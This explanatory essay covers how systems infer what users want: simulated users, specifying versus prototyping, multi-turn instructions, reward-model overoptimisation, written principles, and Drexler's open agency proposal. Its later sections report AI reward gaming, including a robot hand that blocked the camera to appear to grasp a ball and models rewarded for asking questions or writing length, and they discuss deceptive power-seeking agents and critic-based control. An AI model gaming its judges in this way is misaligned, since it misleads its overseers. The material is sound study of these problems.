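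One way around this is to ask how the user expects the system to do the job, instead of asking about one detail at a time. In the rent example, a customer who describes the payment they expect will mention the credit card and the end of the month, even if the chatbot would never have asked about them. The models still have to draw the right conclusions. Sikes and Sreedharan gave models the person's full plan for each puzzle. Without asking any questions, the strongest model with complete results, Qwen3.5-27B, identified exactly the right hidden goals in 15–56% of cases, depending on the type of puzzle.

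### How far can simulated users be trusted?

Much of this evidence comes from language models playing the user, because training and testing with people is slow and expensive. Several studies have compared these simulated users with real ones:

| Study | How simulated users differed from people |
|---|---|
| *Lost in Simulation* (2026) | They asked questions in 19% of their turns (people: 10%) and used polite phrases in 39% (people: 20%) |
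| *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) | They spoke to a cooking assistant much more often than 45 human participants did |
| *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) | The best one scored 76.0 out of 100 for resembling real users, while people scored 92.7 |

The choice of simulator also matters. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between simulated and real behaviour, which varied between models. Combining simulators with different strengths narrowed the gap. Accuracy also depends on the subject. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 imitated people's judgements about articles and email addresses well, but not their judgements about stealing bread.

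An unrealistic simulator can still be good enough to train on. The assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues trained entirely on simulated users also helped real people, though the benefit was much smaller. Training raised scores on several measures of similarity to the target by 0.04 to 0.20 with simulated users and by 0.01 to 0.03 with real people. The real people had written fuller requests and stopped after about three questions, so the assistant had less missing information to find and fewer chances to ask for it.

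People also lost patience differently from the simulated user, whose impatient version stopped after a random number of questions, whatever the assistant had asked. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that real people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, a simulator could learn to keep answering while important details are missing, which would better test whether an assistant asks about those details first.

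A more basic limitation is that the simulated users in these experiments usually know the answers before the system asks anything. The simulated client in *SWE-Clar* has a complete list of requirements, and the simulated user who helps recreate a photograph has a full description of it. These experiments can test whether a system recovers details the user has left out, but not how it handles details the user hasn't decided. A simulated hiker with a full description of her icon can say at once whether it should look rugged or friendly, while the real hiker may need to see both versions before she can choose.

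## Should a large project be specified first or prototyped first?

The hiker can choose between a rugged icon and a friendly one in seconds. Versions of a whole app take much longer to build and judge, so she has more reason to decide things on paper first. Software engineers have argued for decades about how much to decide before programming, and Kwan and Berry describe the two sides in *Specify First or Build First?* Researchers say it is illogical to start programming before knowing what to program. Programmers and their managers reply that requirements will change during the work anyway, so starting later only makes the project finish later.

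### Seven student teams

Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt ran the oldest direct test in 1982 and published it two years later as *Prototyping versus Specifying*. Seven teams of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had ten weeks to build the same program, which estimated the cost of software projects. Four teams had to present a requirements document in week three and a design document in week six. The other three had to demonstrate a working prototype in week five instead. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the average results:

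| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per team | 584 | 325 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Lines of code per hour | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Functionality, out of 10 | 6.08 | 4.78 |
| Robustness, out of 10 | 5.13 | 3.89 |
| Ease of use, out of 10 | 3.25 | 4.67 |
| Ease of learning, out of 10 | 3.71 | 4.89 |

The prototyping teams did about 45% less work than the specifying teams and wrote about 40% less code. Both wrote code at about the same speed, so the prototyping teams saved time by building less. According to Kwan and Berry, a specifying team would welcome a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would promise it only if there was time.

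The specifying teams produced more coherent designs, and their programs were easier to integrate and less likely to crash or lose data. Yet most students said they would rather maintain one of the prototyped programs, perhaps because those programs had less code. The four ratings add up to almost the same total for both groups (18.17 and 18.23), so which method did better depends on which qualities matter most.

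Seven teams can't establish much. They can be divided into a group of four and a group of three in 35 ways, so even if the method made no difference, the three teams with the fewest hours would all be in the prototyping group one time in 35. No single measure could give stronger evidence than that. Programmers also differ in ability. Kwan and Berry cite a 1965 experiment in which one experienced programmer was 28 times as effective as another with the same experience. In a team of two or three, one such person could decide the result.

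The prototyping teams also had more programming experience, averaging 53 months against 36 for the specifying teams. They were smaller too, with seven people in three teams against 11 in four. Per person, they worked about 34% fewer hours, a smaller saving than the team figures show. The researchers who ran the experiment rated the programs themselves.

The task probably favoured prototyping. A published book supplied the formulas, and about 70% of the code went into the user interface, which is easier to judge on a screen than from a document. A program with a simple interface and complicated rules might have given the opposite result.

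### Mixing the two

Boehm and colleagues recommended mixing specification and prototyping for most large projects. In 1990 Mathiassen and colleagues tried this with two student teams at Aalborg University in Denmark, who built the same program using Boehm's *spiral model*. In each cycle, a team identifies the project's main risks and writes a specification or builds a prototype to resolve them. It then reviews the result and plans the next cycle.

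The two teams averaged 7.2 for functionality, 7.8 for robustness, 7.0 for ease of use and 6.0 for ease of learning, higher than both earlier groups on every measure. But they had better computers and fewer competing courses, and they had helped to design the experiment. They also averaged 743 hours of work per team, 27% more than the specifying teams. Two of the three people who rated the programs had supervised the teams.

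Mathiassen and colleagues therefore put little weight on the totals and more on the pattern. Robustness had been the prototyping teams' weakest quality and was the mixed teams' strongest. This fits the idea that writing things down protects qualities that a quick demonstration doesn't show, though two teams are only weak evidence.

### The case for more study first

Kwan and Berry also gathered evidence from larger projects. An analysis of 25 NASA projects, including the Hubble Space Telescope and the Voyager probes, compared how much each spent on studying the problem with how far it exceeded its budget. The overrun was as high as 165% where study took 4% of the development cost, and as low as 20% where it took 23%.

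Study may have prevented expensive mistakes, or, as Kwan and Berry point out, it may only have produced better estimates. A project that ends up costing $120 million has overrun by 20% if the estimate was $100 million and by 167% if the estimate was $45 million. The comparison could also be partly circular. If the development cost includes the overrun, any project that runs far over budget will seem to have spent a small share on study.

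Their second case is a drawing program that Lihua Ou wrote for Berry himself. Berry kept sending her back to the requirements, which she wrote in the form of a user's manual and revised until she had 11 versions:

| Phase | Planned months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1 | 1 |
| Requirements | 2 | 4.9 |
| Design and programming | 4 | 2.4 |
| Testing | 2 | 1.7 |
| Reserve | 1 | 0 |

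Ou finished on time even though the requirements took nearly five months, and she got the program running on a second operating system. However, Berry had already used prototypes that earlier students had built, so he knew unusually well what he wanted. The project shows how well a specification can work after someone else has done the prototyping. It also had only one developer and one customer.

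A power plant control system in Latvia comes closer to a test of specification alone. A shortage of funds delayed the start twice, and the analysts used each delay to revise the requirements. They came to believe a program based on their first version would have been a disaster. By the third version, they had decided to adapt existing software instead of writing their own. The finished system stayed within budget but started almost six months late.

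Two surveys of software companies support prototyping early. Among the 29 internet products in the first survey, those that got market feedback earlier tended to be of higher quality. Among the 29 other projects in the second, those with early prototypes tended to have fewer defects and higher productivity. Projects with more complete requirements documents were also more productive, but that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for other practices. Both surveys relied on companies' own answers to questionnaires.

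### Two ways of working with AI

Generative AI has made both the prototype and the document much cheaper. Each now has a popular way of working built around it.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term *vibe coding* in early 2025. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) gives a loose and a strict definition. In the loose sense, a person describes what they want in ordinary language, a language model writes the code, and the person steers it with further messages. In the strict sense, the person also reads little or none of the code and judges it mainly by what it does. Vibe coding is a generate-and-select loop, usually with one candidate per round. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (Meske, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main change is that the system now infers intent from conversation,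 whereas a programmer once had to encode it exactly.

In *specification-driven development*, a written specification comes first and guides the agent that writes the code. With popular tools, the work starts with a description of what the software should do, followed by a plan and then a list of tasks. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found such specifications in more than 73,000 public code repositories, almost all of them added since the start of 2025. An agent usually writes the draft, which can take just minutes, and the developer corrects it. Some of the 21 practitioners interviewed for the study said that reading the draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided. A specification can therefore serve as a kind of prototype for the user to react to.

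In practice, people mix the two methods. Most of those who explained their choice wrote specifications for large features and skipped them for small fixes. Some built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted. But most users of these tools read the specifications only in part or had another agent review them. Specifications also went out of date. If a later change extends a login's expiry from 30 minutes to 60 and nobody updates the specification, a new agent reading the file would get the wrong instruction.

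Experience affects how people check the result. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who practise vibe coding. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's strengths and weaknesses. But about 45% of the professionals said they always checked it before use, and only non-developers said they never did. People with less experience also tended to ask the model to try again instead of finding the fault themselves. These answers are self-reported, so they may not match what people do.

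### Few controlled comparisons

Much of the writing about these methods doesn't measure their effects. Siddeeq and colleagues found 109 sources that discussed productivity, 22 of which only asserted an effect. Most comparable sources reported faster work at first and code that was harder to maintain later, but some reported the opposite. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) argues for writing specifications and cites two controlled experiments in which AI help cut completion times by about 56% and 31%. Both experiments compared working with AI to working without it, so they can't show whether to specify or prototype first.

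Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, come closer to answering this question. They had 72 people use ChatGPT to write a short program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether there were enough resources to meet a set of requests. One group could start prompting immediately. The second group first filled in a short template covering points such as the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. The third group first filled in a longer template that also asked what must always be true, what the program must never do, how it should handle unusual cases and how it should choose between equally valid results.

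The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. The short template reduced failures by 8.7% compared with no template, and the long one reduced them by 47.2%. People who hadn't written the detailed requirements overestimated their programs' correctness by about 23 percentage points.

The long template's headings closely resemble the categories that the researchers used for the hidden tests, so they prompted people to think about exactly what the tests would check. A template written by someone who hadn't seen the tests might help less. The experiment also left out the main advantage of prototyping, since no customer tried the first version and said what was wrong with it.

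The researchers later added a requirement, such as a rule that no Friday meeting may start after three o'clock. Programs built from detailed specifications more often lost some working behaviour when people made the change, but those that did lost less of it. They may have broken more often partly because they had more working behaviour to lose.

A plan that an agent writes for itself seems to help less. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which has agents extend the same program repeatedly, asking them for a written plan first made the early code cleaner. But the code still got worse with each extension, and the share of programs that passed the strictest tests fell by 3.6 percentage points.

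### Instructions all at once or in pieces

Another possible drawback of prototyping with AI is that the system learns what the user wants over many messages and may not combine them well. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by taking 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and splitting each into small pieces. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the details in later messages.

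Fifteen models received each instruction in three forms: the original, a list of all its pieces in one message, and one piece at a time from a simulated user. They scored 95% as well with the list as with the original, but their scores were 39% lower on average when the pieces came one at a time. Since the list contained the same pieces, the drop came from spreading them over a conversation rather than from how the researchers had split the instruction.

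The models lost much more reliability than ability. Their best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They tended to answer too early, guess missing details and then keep parts of their wrong answers. A model told only "20 an hour" and "60 in total" may answer three hours. Melting lowers the rate to 12 an hour, so the answer should be five hours, but a model told about the melting later may try to patch its first solution instead of starting again.

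On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 when it received the original instruction whole and 59 when it received it in pieces. It scored 77 when the user restated all the pieces in a final message, and 91 when it received them as a list with no earlier conversation. So a user who has worked out what they want by talking to a model may do best to start a new conversation and put it all in one message.

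Newer models handle pieces much better, at least on simple tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, ran a similar test in which the user revealed details in two later messages:

| Model and task | All at once | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025 experiment), arithmetic | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025 experiment), database queries | 93% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026 experiment), arithmetic | 99% | 96% |
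| GPT-5.5 (2026 experiment), database queries | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026 experiment), repairing software | 86% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026 experiment), searching for answers | 65% | 46% |

The newer experiment used fewer pieces than the older one and a different set of database questions. Fewer pieces may not explain the improvement, though, because in 2025 even two pieces made GPT-4o unreliable. The large fall in search is also hard to interpret, since GPT-5.5 scored 57% in longer conversations where the user also changed details and switched tasks.

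In the newer test, changing a detail did little harm, but switching to a related task lowered GPT-5.5's arithmetic score from 99% to 87.5%. Training may reduce these problems further. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved results by training models to keep a short running memory of the conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models can largely close the gap by learning from their own answers to complete instructions.

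On larger programming tasks, giving the requirements in stages can work better than giving them all at the start. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks that each extended an existing program. The models completed 40% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at the start, 52% when the requirements came in stages, and 64% when they also received reports of what was broken. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 59%, 69% and 72% under the same three conditions.

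This doesn't contradict the snowball experiment, because an agent can build and test the first feature of a program before hearing about the second, while nobody can answer the question about Jay from its first message. The staged runs also gave the agents more turns to work. Feng and colleagues didn't test agents that received all the requirements at the start and then got reports of what was broken, so the extra turns may account for much of the gain.

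### What each round costs

The choice also depends on how long each round takes. In the runs with corrections, the agents received an average of 2.3 new requests and 2.4 corrections per task after the first message. A person sending those messages would have had to look at about six versions.

Suppose the hiker wants an agent to build a route planner for her app. She could write a short request in ten minutes and need six rounds to get what she wants, or spend three hours on a specification and need two. Each round consists of the agent's run and her review. With these invented figures, the total time is as follows, with her own working time in brackets:

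| Agent's run | Her review | Short request, six rounds | Specification, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | **1 h 40 min** (1 h 10 min) | 3 h 30 min (3 h 20 min) |
| 5 minutes | 2 hours | 12 h 40 min (12 h 10 min) | **7 h 10 min** (7 h) |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 156 h 10 min (12 h 10 min) | **55 h** (7 h) |

The specification takes 170 extra minutes to write and saves four rounds, so the project finishes sooner with one if a round takes more than about 43 minutes. She should start with a prototype when both the run and the review are short. If the agent works for a day before she sees any output, the specification saves her more than four days.

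The middle row shows why fast generation doesn't always favour prototyping. The agent needs only five minutes, but it produces so much that she needs two hours to check it. If she can do other things while it runs, a faster agent saves her no time. She could cut her reviews short, like a developer quoted by Agarwal and colleagues, who said of an agent that changes a thousand lines at once, "I'm not reading it". But then she would miss more mistakes.

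The table also assumes that she knows what she wants before she sees the planner. Suppose the first day-long run has a 50% chance of showing her something that makes another run necessary. A further round takes 26 hours, so the expected delay is 13 hours. Three quick sketches, each taking five minutes to make and ten to review, would take 45 minutes. If they halved the chance of a second run, they would cut the expected delay by 6.5 hours. They would save none of her own time, because the half hour she spends reviewing them equals the average review time she avoids. Sketches are therefore most useful when she is in a hurry or long runs are expensive.

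The sketches would help her decide how the map should look and how to draw a route on it. They would be little help in checking that the planner keeps a saved route when the phone has no signal, so she needs to put that requirement in writing. Similarly, the 1982 teams that wrote specifications did better on robustness than on ease of use.

Writing some requirements as automatic tests would also make later rounds quicker. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, 11.4% of the requirements that had worked at one stage failed a later check. If the failures were independent, someone with ten working features would have a 70% chance of later finding at least one broken. With tests, the hiker can spend most of her review on what is new instead of trying every old feature again after each change.

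## What happens when choices or written rules are used to steer powerful AI?

So far, the hiker has judged every icon and program herself. A company that trains a language model for millions of people can't judge each answer by hand, so it builds an automatic judge from people's choices or from written rules and trains the model to score well with it. The judge is a proxy for what people want, and the damage from its errors depends on how hard the training pushes for high scores.

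### Picking the best of 16

The simplest way to optimise for a score is to generate several candidates and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose a model writes 16 answers whose quality follows a bell curve. If the scores matched quality exactly, the top-scoring answer would be 1.77 standard deviations better than the average answer, the same figure as for the hiker's 16 unrelated icons.

Now suppose that each rating is the answer's quality plus an independent error, which also follows a bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the quality to expect behind a given rating, with both measured from their averages:

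expected quality = rating × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Suppose a judge's rating of an answer is the sum of its quality, with a variance of 1, and an independent error, with a variance of 3. The ratings then have a standard deviation of 2 and correlate 0.5 with quality, so the judge picks the better of two answers two times in three. The highest of 16 ratings will be about 1.77 × 2 = 3.53 points above average. On average, 0.88 of those points come from quality and the other 2.65 from error. The expected gain in quality is half of what a perfect judge would achieve.

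A gain of 0.88 is still useful because it puts the answer ahead of about 81% of the answers the model would write. But getting the full 1.77 with this judge would take nearly 3,000 answers instead of 16.

### When a few ratings are badly wrong

If the judge's errors follow a bell curve, generating more candidates always helps, even if only slowly. That stops being true if the judge occasionally makes enormous mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes *light-tailed* errors from *heavy-tailed* ones, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger. If errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, an extremely high rating almost always comes from an extreme error.

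Kwa and colleagues prove this for a system that accepts only answers rated above some threshold. They assume that the errors are independent of quality and have somewhat heavier tails than the basic definition of heavy tails requires. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted answers falls back to that of a random answer. If the errors instead have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

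A cruder example shows how the gain disappears. Suppose that one answer in 100 contains a phrase that earns it the top rating regardless of its quality, and that the judge breaks ties at random. Otherwise, the ratings correlate 0.5 with quality, as before:

| Answers generated | True gain, bell-curve errors only | True gain, with the overrated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
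| 100 | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.00 |

With 16 answers, there is a 15% chance that at least one contains the phrase, so the flaw does little harm. With 1,000, at least one almost certainly does, and the system picks an average answer despite having 1,000 to choose from. Someone who tested the judge on small batches could easily miss the problem.

### Training on human comparisons

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, uses this kind of selection to train a language model. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer, usually with the logistic choice model described earlier. The reward model then serves as a model of the user and does most of the selecting in a generate-and-select loop. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

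Training usually also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

objective = average score − β × KL

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If β is 1 and one answer scores two points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 7.4. The reward model therefore reweights answers the original model could already write, as picking from a batch does.

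The same measure, KL divergence, applies to picking the best of *n* answers, where it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For 16 answers, that is 1.84 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than picking did, but the relationship between the reward model's score and the true score was similar for both.

The penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. If an answer scoring one million appears once in every 10,000 replies, it raises the average score by about 100, even though the other 9,999 replies are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, some trained model can reach any average score this way with almost no penalty.

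Kwa and colleagues then looked for this problem in two open reward models, and the scores mostly appeared light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models scored too highly. Producing the best such string 1% of the time would have moved a chat model by 13.35 nats and raised its average score by only 0.026, too little to justify the penalty. That is reassuring about those two models, though the search may have missed better strings. The proofs of good results also assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

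### How much optimisation is too much?

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers that the large model had labelled. They then optimised for the small models' scores and measured how the large model's score changed.

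The true score rose at first and then fell. For picking the best of *n*, it followed the curve

true score = d(α − βd)

where *d* is the square root of the KL, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty). The true score peaks at d = α/2β, after which further optimisation makes the answers worse. The researchers chose this formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000.

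Bell-curve errors alone can't explain the fall, because the formula gives a higher expected quality for every higher rating. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

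Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline, but Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one:

true gain ∝ √min(K, ln M)

*K* is how far the trained model may move from the original, in nats, and *M* is the number of comparisons. The second limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. In the theoretical model, a system has no information about an answer that nobody has compared, so on average it can't do better than the best of those 2*M*. The expected maximum of a sample from a bell curve grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the sample's size.

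The rule accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the true score when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. It could have failed in practice, because real reward models can generalise from one answer to another.

Under this rule, collecting more comparisons improves results slowly. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles ln *M*, so the achievable gain rises by only about 41%. The permitted movement *K* should also grow with ln *M*, because moving further than the data supports risks a decline like the one in 2022.

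New comparisons may be more useful if people compare the model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining the reward model in several rounds reduces the decline caused by unfamiliar answers but does nothing about ordinary noise in the ratings. The hiker's loop has the same advantage because she always judges the latest batch rather than a prediction based on last week's.

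### Evaluators who can be fooled

Both experiments treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that real people may also choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. In their example, people judged video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

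More clips from the same camera would not have helped, since every evaluator would have made the same mistake. Selection makes this mistake worse than a random one, because if one clip in 100 happens to look like a successful grasp, training reinforces the behavior it shows. People can make the same kind of error when judging text. Zheng and colleagues found that users accepted more faulty answers after an assistant had asked them two questions. A system trained on acceptance would therefore learn to ask questions whether or not they improved the answers.

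What an AI judge rates highly can also differ from what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He thinks the model is very good at pursuing what "an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be the same thing. This is a commentator's impression of a new model, not a measurement, but it fits what one would expect from strong optimisation against an imperfect judge.

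The tests developers use to look for such behaviour are also proxies. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. It cautioned that evaluations like these only approximate real-world misalignment, and it hadn't tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Training on written principles

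A developer can write down what makes an answer good instead of collecting a comparison for every kind of answer. A *constitution* is a set of principles for a model's character and conduct. A *model specification* is usually more detailed and may include example cases. A *rubric* lists the criteria a judge should use to grade one kind of task.

Anthropic introduced a method called *constitutional AI* in 2022. In the first stage, the model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle, and rewrites it. It is then trained on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. These picks are used to train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning as in RLHF. Other methods train the model to reason about the written rules themselves before answering.

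Written principles therefore change who selects among the outputs, but the method is still selection. If the AI judge's picks correlate 0.5 with what the people who wrote the principles meant, taking the best of 16 gives the same 0.88. The developer gains a text that people can read and dispute, and a judge that can apply it to millions of answers.

Some evidence on how well a text steers an AI judge comes from a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*. They had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a language model, then asked other models which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. They varied the guidance that the models received. These are the percentages of correct answers:

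| Model | No guidance | Researchers' rubric | Examples of ratings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |

Each figure is uncertain by around ten points, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance. Still, every model did at least slightly better with the rubric, while examples seemed to help some models and mislead Opus 5. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts in their explanations, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. As with the spreadsheet codes, the examples fit more than one rule.

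Each proposal answered a motivating question. The rubric told judges not to focus on how well it did so, but the models often ignored this instruction. When they compared two proposals written for the same question, their explanations suggested that the question had driven the decision 42% of the time. Removing the question from what the models saw worked better than telling them not to focus on it, and raised their accuracy on 18 such pairs by 17 percentage points.

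### Principles that conflict or leave a case open

A longer text is more likely to contain contradictions. Twenty principles form 190 pairs, and nobody writes a rule for resolving each possible conflict. If a constitution requires a model to be honest and kind, for example, the two principles may favour different answers when a widow asks whether her late husband's poems are any good. Yang and colleagues found such conflicts even among the modest requirements for a product description.

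Ranking the principles settles some of these conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, puts the company's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. But ranking sources can't settle a conflict between two rules from the same source, and strictly ranking honesty above kindness would let a trivial gain in honesty outweigh any amount of cruelty.

Written rules do not cover some other cases. When Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions, 21% of the disagreements were about how to weigh a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty, or how to combine them into one preference. A more detailed rubric could have set the weights if the people writing it had agreed on them. A further 23% arose because the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work on new problems. No rubric could resolve those,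 because the answer depends on facts that nobody had yet established. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal.

An AI judge has to pick an answer even where the constitution contradicts itself or leaves the matter open. It will probably fall back on tendencies from its earlier training, as a model does when a prompt omits something, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever it picked. The trained model can therefore end up following a rule that isn't in the constitution. A developer could look for such cases by giving the same constitution to several judges and studying where their answers differ, as TiCoder does with candidate programs. But judges with the same tendencies would agree, so the developer would miss the gap.

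### Competing plans in place of one agent

Training on comparisons and training on principles both aim to produce one system that people can trust to act well. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler proposes an arrangement that depends less on getting any one system right. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose with the critics' help, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps. He contrasts this *open agency* with the single agent that many discussions of AI risk assume:

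| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, and may include gaining power | Arrive as prompts to several planning systems |
| Plans | Inside the agent, possibly unreadable or secret | Written out, compared and mostly discarded |
| Actions | The agent acts, perhaps against opposition | Task-focused agents take limited steps with budgets and schedules |
| Control | People confront a powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitors report results, and people revise the plan |

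Travel planning is one of Drexler's smaller examples. Suppose the hiker wants a two-week trek. A planning system suggests ten routes, and other systems check them for avalanche risk, cost and missed connections. She picks one, and a booking agent with a fixed budget reserves the huts. None of these systems has the goal of giving her a good holiday by whatever means it can find. Drexler thinks the same pattern could work for building a factory or developing a drug.

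The proposal assumes that planning doesn't require an agent with goals of its own. A language model can write many different plans in response to a prompt, and people can discard most of them. It also assumes that large projects already divide into planning, management, work and auditing, because these tasks need different skills and someone has to be accountable for each. Drexler argues that merging them into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and only appear simpler. He accepts that a single agent is fine for driving a car or playing a board game.

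He also distinguishes a system's role from its ability, since one very capable model, or copies of it, could fill every role. Safety is supposed to come from the structure, in which each system gets a limited task and others check its work. Each system then only needs to "usually do approximately what humans intend".

The first premise fits current systems less well than it did in 2023, when Drexler could describe language models as systems that don't seek goals. Coding agents now plan, act and report on their own work in a single run, so a developer who wants an open agency has to separate these roles deliberately. Drexler did anticipate agents built from language models, but thought them opaque and perhaps a poor starting point for safe AI.

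### Why the critics need to differ

Drexler asks for critics that are diverse and independent, and the best-of-16 calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose there are 16 plans, and that each critic's ratings correlate 0.5 with their true value, as before. Averaging several critics cancels the errors they make separately but leaves the errors they share:

| Critics | True gain if all errors are independent | True gain if half the error variance is shared |
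|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 9 | 1.53 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.12 |

If critics share half of their error variance, any number of them will do worse than three independent critics. Copies of one model with different instructions would probably share much of their error, and models from different companies may too. Baig and colleagues found that models were generally worse at choosing between proposals for the same question, and that most models tended to be swayed by the question itself. They also found that reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. This is easier to deal with, because asking in both orders can offset it.

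The planners can also share a flaw. If all ten trekking routes rely on an out-of-date map, even a perfect critic can only pick the best of the ten. A critic with a newer map can reject them all, which is one reason to let critics ask for new plans instead of just ranking the ones they receive.

### Can critics and people tell which plan is better?

*TASTE* gives a rough idea of how well current models could do the critics' job. In the main test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices in 60% of 92 pairs. Experienced researchers would agree with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. Most of the other models did about as well as guessing.

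The human figure is partly an estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the original rater, and checked which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

If the critic were 60% accurate across all pairs among 16 plans, and both its ratings and the experts' preferences followed a bell curve, the two would have a correlation of about 0.31. The critic's top choice would then be, on average, 0.55 standard deviations better than the average plan by the experts' standards, compared with 1.32 for a critic with 77% accuracy. Both figures are probably too high for real choices, because the benchmark includes only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

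The result looks worse for Drexler's proposal when the pairs are divided by question. Fable 5 judged 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions correctly. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. Competing plans for one goal are pairs of this kind. However, 18 pairs is a very small sample, and some of them involve the same proposals.

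The benchmark supports only tentative conclusions. The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, which suggests that better critics are possible.

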